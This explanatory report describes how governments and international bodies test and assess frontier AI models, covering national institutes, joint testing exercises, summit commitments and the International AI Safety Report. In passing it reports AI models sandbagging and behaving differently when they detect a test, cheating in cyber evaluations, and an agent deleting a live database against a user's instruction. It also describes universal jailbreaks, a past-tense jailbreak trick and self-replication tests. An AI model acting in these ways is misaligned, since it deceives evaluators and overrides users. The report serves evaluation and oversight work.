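# How international institutions monitor frontier AI: testing, risk assessment and information sharing

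## What there is to monitor, and who does it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Governments want to know what the models can do, because the capabilities that help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Since 2023, governments, companies and international organisations have set up separate arrangements to test the models, judge the risks and share information. Most of these arrangements depend on what the companies agree to show.

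### Why governments cannot see for themselves

Frontier models are hard for governments to inspect because the models, their test results and the records of how customers use them sit on developers' servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders usually don't: which data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, so even careful testing of public products can miss the most capable systems. Most outsiders can't afford to build a copy to study, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

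Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting models from theft, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a government reading the report sees the conclusions but only part of the reasoning behind them.

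The speed of AI progress makes this worse. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. That annual report has the same problem. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, concedes that one edition a year cannot keep up, and the report's writers now publish updates between editions.

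Harm from AI can also cross borders. By one count that Bengio and colleagues cite, American developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%. People everywhere use these models, and applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a few of them, so a single fault can affect many countries and industries at once. Most governments that would have to deal with the harm have no developer in their territory to question.

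### Three layers of work

The work can be sorted into three layers. The technical layer consists of the bodies that test models and develop ways to measure them. The assessment layer consists of the bodies that use published and submitted evidence to judge risks. The cooperation layer consists of the arrangements through which companies and governments share information and agree on responses. In food safety, the equivalents are a laboratory that checks lettuce for bacteria, a panel of doctors that uses results from many laboratories to decide how dangerous a strain is, and a national food authority that alerts neighbouring countries so that shops can remove the product.

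The layers classify tasks, and an organisation can work in more than one layer. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models and also does assessment work by providing the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, instead groups them into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, emergency response and the enforcement of standards. It also raises the possibility of hybrid bodies with a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

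Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a single organisation would face conflicting requirements. A broad membership makes its work more politically acceptable but slower. Relying only on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold privately. Their argument concerns assessment, but something similar probably holds for testing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, depend on political backing and industry cooperation. A company that gives one trusted institute access to an unreleased model may well refuse to give the same access to a body with a hundred member states.

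### What counts as evidence

The simplest evidence is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in a standard way, so it is easy to run and makes models easy to compare. Once most models score near the top, however, it no longer separates them. Models can also often reach the right answer to multiple-choice questions by a shortcut. Scores can also fail to reflect how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

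Tests of agents on long tasks are meant to be closer to real work. An agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little supervision. METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long people take to do it. It then has models attempt the same tasks and estimates each model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a figure of about a working week for recent models, with the time horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

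A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same increase in task difficulty. The usual method assumes that it does, because it treats difficulty as rising linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

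The choice of tasks also matters, because a week-long time horizon on automatically checkable tasks does not mean a model can do a week's work in any job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers work that is hard to mark automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

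In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Experts in fields such as hacking or biology look for ways to get dangerous help from it and change tactics as they go, so they can find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. Simple changes sometimes work, and researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. But results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has.

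Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a novice do something dangerous. One group works with the model, a similar group works with ordinary sources, and the difference between their results is the uplift. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mentions trials of this kind that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uplift is close to what a security ministry wants to know. But researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks, and it remains hard to tell how far a lack of materials would still stop a real attacker.

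With all of these tests, success tells you more than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have had too little time, given it the wrong tools or asked in the wrong way. The model may also have performed below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not make the risk low. Before testers can conclude that a model lacks an ability, they have to show that they tried hard enough to draw it out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that if a system can hide capabilities from its evaluators, legally compulsory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. In 2025 several developers released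 new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Developers' own reports contain information that nobody else can know. One such report is the "system card", which comes out with a new model and gives test results and known limitations. Another is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. But the company decides what to report, and it has a commercial reason to keep testing short, since a delayed release can lose customers to a less careful competitor.

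Incident reports cover harm that has already happened. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects such cases from the media. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that the monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. Qiao and colleagues caution that software sorts the records and that press coverage affects the totals, so the rise does not measure the growth in harm itself. Near misses inside a company rarely reach the press. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents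 and sharing near misses. Incident counts are also of little use for catastrophes that have not happened yet, so governments have to rely on tests and expert judgment for those.

### The summits and their promises

Several of today's arrangements go back to a series of international AI summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned the study that became the International AI Safety Report. Four major developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute this access.

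At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to today's network of national testing institutes. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed, in a separate statement, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

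These commitments are voluntary but quite demanding on paper. In the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assess its models' risks before deployment, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework along these lines by the next summit.

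The provisions on information are less strict. Companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should then share the details with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". The text does not give a similar role to the governments of other countries where people use the model. Each company also sets its own thresholds and need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its risks.

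Four more companies joined later, making twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from after the deadline, shows twelve published frameworks and six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve. Of those, nine contained capability thresholds (levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which extra safeguards are due), nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Some of the published frameworks therefore lacked the central promise made in Seoul. Still, no company had published such a document before September 2023, and outsiders can now at least compare a developer's actions with its published framework.

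The Paris summit of February 2025 mattered for monitoring mainly because it was the deadline for these frameworks. The United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, thirteen developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Asianet Newsable. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes these as commitments to publish, by the next summit in Switzerland, anonymised and aggregated findings on how people use AI, and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Usage data is valuable because it has been among the hardest information for governments to get, but governments will learn more from it about jobs and adoption than about dangerous capabilities.

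### Who does what

| Body | Layer it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| National institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical |
| METR and other private evaluators | Technical |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") | Technical, with some cooperation |
| International AI Safety Report | Assessment |
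| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assessment |
| OECD incident monitor | Assessment |
| OECD reporting framework for AI companies (the Hiroshima framework) | Cooperation |
| EU AI Office, to which companies must report | Cooperation |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Cooperation |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Cooperation |
| AI summits | Cooperation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in July 2026 | Cooperation |

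## National testing institutes and their international network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published enough about its work for an outsider to follow a test from start to finish. The British government set it up in 2023, and by December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Other governments have similar institutes, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that tries to make their tests comparable.

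### How the UK institute tests a model

To test a closed model, which outsiders cannot download, an institute needs access from the developer, who grants it voluntarily and can refuse or delay. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, developers let the institute query checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, through a programming interface. Some of these checkpoints are not yet public, and some have different safeguards from the public version. The institute often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on its own examples), so it may miss abilities that extra training would bring out. Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because the trained parameters are free for anyone to download.

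The institute chooses tasks based on possible harms. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of human control over AI, weak safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion. In most areas it combines quick tests with slower ones. For biology and chemistry, it wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, which gave the institute a human baseline. In longer tasks, a model has to write a full laboratory protocol. The short cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a weakness in a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The longer ones take place in a "cyber range", a simulated computer network where an attack takes many consecutive steps.

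Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. In one experiment, testers spent two weeks improving the scaffold, and a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach 25% success with the best scaffold, the model needed about 13% of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) that it needed with an unoptimised one. The number of tokens a model is allowed to use also matters. The institute has run short cyber tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, and cyber ranges with a limit of 100 million.

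The testers also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They ran an automatic monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. This is weak reassurance because models that the institute told to underperform could do so subtly, and its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

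Scoring is simple when the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. For laboratory protocols, grading models give marks from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. To validate the marks, the institute had some of the protocols tested in a real laboratory. It normally runs every task ten times per model, calculates a success rate for each task and averages the rates. The standard error, which measures how far that average might be off by chance, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the task rates and n is the number of tasks. If s is 0.4, then 25 tasks give a standard error of 8 percentage points and 100 tasks give 4. Running the same 25 tasks more often would help much less, because it would not increase n.

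Automatic scoring can also pass a model that cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer as well as its score.

The institute's last step is to report its results. For its first two years it shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report gives aggregate results without naming models or companies. During 2026 the institute published more results for named models. It still withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

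### What the tests have found

In the latest edition of its Trends Report, from December 2025, UK AISI reports that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On 11 simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other computers, the best score rose from under 5% to over 60%, though models still struggled with the later steps, such as keeping a copy running.

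In biology, models exceeded the expert baseline of 38% by up to 60% in relative terms, so the best model scored about 61%. The institute also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 54% in the AI group. People who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

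Safeguards improved unevenly. For every system it tested, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets past a model's refusals across a range of harmful requests. This took an expert about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another, released six months later. Across models, resistance to attack had almost no correlation with general ability and seemed to depend on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

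Some of these figures went out of date within months. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Only six tasks in the set take a person eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them every time, so the institute could no longer estimate the length of the tasks they could complete.

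In July 2026 UK AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber performance. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous ability that the institute finds in a closed model may therefore be available to anyone within a year, without the developer's safeguards.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is an example of a report on a single model. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed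 a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it was inside, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

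The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the industrial range in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance strongly affects the results. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and from about 26% to 88% for six. The rise from three to six could be partly luck, though the first completion of the industrial range also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable. A government that tests one checkpoint before release may therefore not know what the next one can do.

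By December 2026, newer models had surpassed the April results. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range simulates the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they could do for someone who got past those safeguards. An ordinary customer would probably see more refusals.

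### The Network and its change of name

If every country tests in its own way, a government can't easily interpret another institute's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to fix this. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, credits the agency's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with founding the Network in November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies developed the AI models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

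The Network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, describes its three original tracks of work as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for advanced AI. It also records that after the Paris summit in February 2025, the members did not settle who would chair the Network until July. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, and the Network took its present name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the Network as having "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. The UK became the Network's coordinator for 2026.

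The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name and no longer has a broad mission to assess risks. NIST openly gives a national reason for CAISI's participation, which is to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The ten members stayed the same, and the Network still has no power to demand models from companies. Its joint tests had concentrated on methods from the beginning, so the new name in some ways describes its work better. Individual members could still test for dangerous abilities, and the UK institute's Mythos Preview results came out four months after the change.

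### Three joint exercises

The Network has carried out three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Benchmarks for mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safety and cybersecurity benchmarks, ten languages |
| July 2025 | Anonymised: two agents and two judges in one strand, two agents in the other | About 1,500 tasks on data leaks and fraud in nine languages, plus two cybersecurity benchmarks |

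The November 2024 pilot used a single Meta model that anyone could download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the pilot was meant to explore questions of method, not to produce new safety findings. According to Korea AISI, the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the pilot, which used Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as testing software. The members learned that they could test in several languages but needed to align their methods.

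Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the February 2025 exercise. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the main question was whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Translation and grading can affect the results, because a translated question may be milder or harsher than the original, and graders in different countries may disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Korea AISI lists both problems among the lessons from the exercise, along with the limits of automatic scoring. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), treats the quality of refusals separately from whether the safeguards worked.

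The July 2025 exercise was the largest and tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one of which covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud. Singapore led that strand, and France and Kenya wrote new tasks and tools for it. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, and six members translated the material into their own languages and marked the results. The nine languages included English, Mandarin, Farsi, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

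The agents often behaved unsafely. They passed about 40% of the time in English, only slightly more often than in the other languages overall, and on some kinds of task they did worse in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and about 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The models and topics were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools.

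The choice of judge mattered more than the language. Two language models and people who spoke the languages marked the agents' behaviour. One model disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases, the other in about 28%. The effect on an agent's score depends on which way the judges disagree. If people judge 40 of 100 agent runs safe and the model judge wrongly passes 23 of the others, the score rises from 40% to 63%. If it instead wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 11, the score rises only to 41%. In most languages the model judges were more lenient than people, so an institute that relied on them would probably overestimate the agents' safety.

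The UK institute led the cybersecurity strand. It ran two benchmarks with Australia and the EU AI Office, at first using identical settings of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each of the three then varied a setting. One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other. In between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, the test computers had faults. A better agent could have worked around these faults, but an institute that looked only at the final score might have blamed the model for them.

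Doubling the token budget to 5 million added almost no successes. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview's results in the UK institute's ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens. Those tasks were different and much longer, but the contrast suggests that advice about settings can go out of date when a new generation of models arrives.

Nine of the ten members took part in the second and third exercises. The United States is not on either list of participants. UK AISI had not posted a fourth exercise by autumn 2026.

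### What the best practice document asks

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is non-binding. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is mainly for third-party evaluators, the private and public bodies that test models built by others.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. The Network asks evaluators to decide before they begin why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure. They should then check that the benchmark measures that ability, that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If a language model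 does the marking, they should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

Some of the most specific advice concerns elicitation. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until a model does well on certain questions can no longer use those questions for a fair score. The Network therefore suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% that testers don't look at until the final test. With 200 questions, that might mean 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network notes that a very large set could use a smaller share for tuning.

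Evaluators should also run each item several times, report the uncertainty and keep complete logs. The logs should include the model's version and the company that served it, because two providers can run the same model in ways that change its abilities. Evaluators should also read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized the test. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the Network admits that measuring this is an unsolved problem.

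The document mostly covers tests of capability. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it excludes red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. The Network has said that it may cover these topics later and that its next work will pay particular attention to agents.

The Network also leaves open some questions within its scope, including whether a cheaper, smaller version of a test counts as good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should keep. Members have published their own partial answers. UK AISI summarises a French paper that recommends starting with a light test and going deeper only if the result could change a decision. A Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible, except for material that could help someone build a weapon or break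 a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including their tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone.

### One model, two scores

Two institutes can follow all this advice and still publish different numbers for the same model. Results from the UK institute show that the differences can come from how the model produces its answers or how testers score them.

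UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the six long cyber tasks mentioned earlier on every attempt. Each task would take a person eight hours or more. Without the cap, the model solved all six every time. An institute would therefore report a reliable success rate of 83% with the cap and 100% without it. UK AISI keeps the cap for its trend line because it cannot calculate the horizon otherwise, but the uncapped figure is more useful for judging how dangerous the model could be.

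Now take scoring. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at the 32-step range in April, and three institutes could describe those same ten attempts like this:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that finish all 32 steps | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Average share of steps completed | 22 of 32, or 69% |
| At least one complete success in ten attempts | Yes |

All three figures are correct. The 30% figure estimates how often a single attempt would work. The 69% figure counts partial progress, which is useful for spotting improvement before any model finishes the task. The third is suited to threats where an attacker can easily retry many times. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with three tries would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once. A real attacker's later tries might be less likely to succeed, because a failed attempt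 can alert the defenders.

In its best practice document, the Network asks evaluators to use the same scoring rule when they compare models. But it lets them choose the rule to fit their purpose and vary the prompts and settings between models to find each model's best performance. The guidance therefore gives readers the information to see why 30% and 69% differ, but two institutes that follow it can still report different figures. Governments that wanted a shared figure, for example to decide when a model had crossed a danger threshold, would still have to agree on the scoring rule in advance.

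### Methods before findings

So far the Network has produced testing methods but no joint judgment about what a leading model can do. Its first two exercises named the models tested, but members did not choose those models to judge their dangers. In the third exercise, they hid the models' names. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the main aim was better testing methods, "not ranking models".

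The Network replies that comparable methods have to come first. UK AISI cites a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The third exercise supports this. If changing the judge can move a safety score by 20 points, a rushed joint verdict from ten institutes on a named model could mostly reflect their own choices of method, and the developer could dismiss it with some justification.

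This argument was good in 2024 but has become weaker. The United Kingdom and the United States have published joint results about named models since November 2024, long before the Network had written any guidance, so publishing such results doesn't require a full set of agreed methods. Lack of access to closed models also doesn't fully explain why the Network hasn't published named results, because any member can download an open-weight model, and the UK institute has already published named results for two. The Network could do the same with its existing methods, as long as it reported the uncertainty and described the test settings.

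### Agreements between pairs of countries

For now, shared findings about named models come from smaller partnerships. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. They evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release that year. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. UK AISI also lists a May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute and a June joint statement with Germany. Germany has no seat of its own in the Network. The EU represents its member states there, though France also has its own seat.

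The partnership with Canada dates from May 2024, and the two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers common security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The British and Canadian institutes are to hold regular exchanges about frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. The governments promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

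Its most practical provision is probably the one on secrecy, which allows sensitive reports to be shared through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A finding about a weakness in a model's safeguards is hard to share widely because anyone who reads it might exploit the weakness, and these countries already have secure ways to exchange such information. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The other six, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the EU, would need another way to receive the same finding.

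## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is the main international attempt to bring together the evidence on AI risks. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. One institute's test results show a government only how some models did on some tasks. To judge how serious a risk is, the government also needs academic studies, company documents and records of real attacks, and some idea of where these sources conflict.

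### Who writes it and who decides

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated the Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and leads a team of more than 30 writers with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. China has a seat on the panel and the United States does not, although many of the writers work at American universities.

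Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute. The other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal with which Bengio is affiliated.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers of the 2026 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer of frontier models.

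The writers then decide which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, that the panel gave only technical feedback, and that the chair has ultimate responsibility. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. No government can delay the International AI Safety Report or weaken a sentence in it, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

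The 2026 edition draws on scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025. It is 220 pages long and cites 1,451 references. These can include company publications, and an asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published or that has mostly company authors. The evidence base excludes test results that remain confidential.

The Report describes what developers and regulators do about a risk and how well that seems to work, but it makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps keep China, the EU and Saudi Arabia on the same panel, since they would be unlikely to agree on what to regulate.

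### What the 2026 edition covers

The February 2026 edition covers what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what emerging risks it poses, and what ways of managing those risks exist and how effective they are. "Emerging risks" are those that arise from the most advanced capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on the areas where the science was considered most uncertain.

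The International AI Safety Report uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. The report does not include a commissioned forecast to choose between them. It cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of recent progress would soon happen in two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

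The second question covers the most topics, from scams and manipulation to job losses. For each topic, the report describes gaps in the evidence, and this is often the most useful part for readers deciding how far to trust the rest.

### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues are most confident about models' knowledge. The best models now match or beat experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory protocols.

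It is harder to show that this knowledge helps anyone build a weapon. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, and the effects were generally not statistically significant. But those studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and they tested models that companies soon replaced. A newer Anthropic study found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues say larger studies need to confirm such results. The UK institute's uplift study on virus protocols came out in December 2025, just after the report's cut-off for evidence.

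The International AI Safety Report varies its wording with the strength of the evidence. It states without qualification that models can provide detailed instructions, but describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the actual risk. It gives no probability of an attack. Some of the uncertainty will be hard to remove, because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or weapons treaties, and governments often classify what they know about state programmes.

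Some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory procedures would still stop most novices, while others think AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet does. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. This matters for policy because helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while helping skilled people makes success more likely among a much smaller group.

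### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It breaks the risk into three conditions: the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. A customer service chatbot, for instance, has fewer opportunities than an agent that can rent computers and move files between them.

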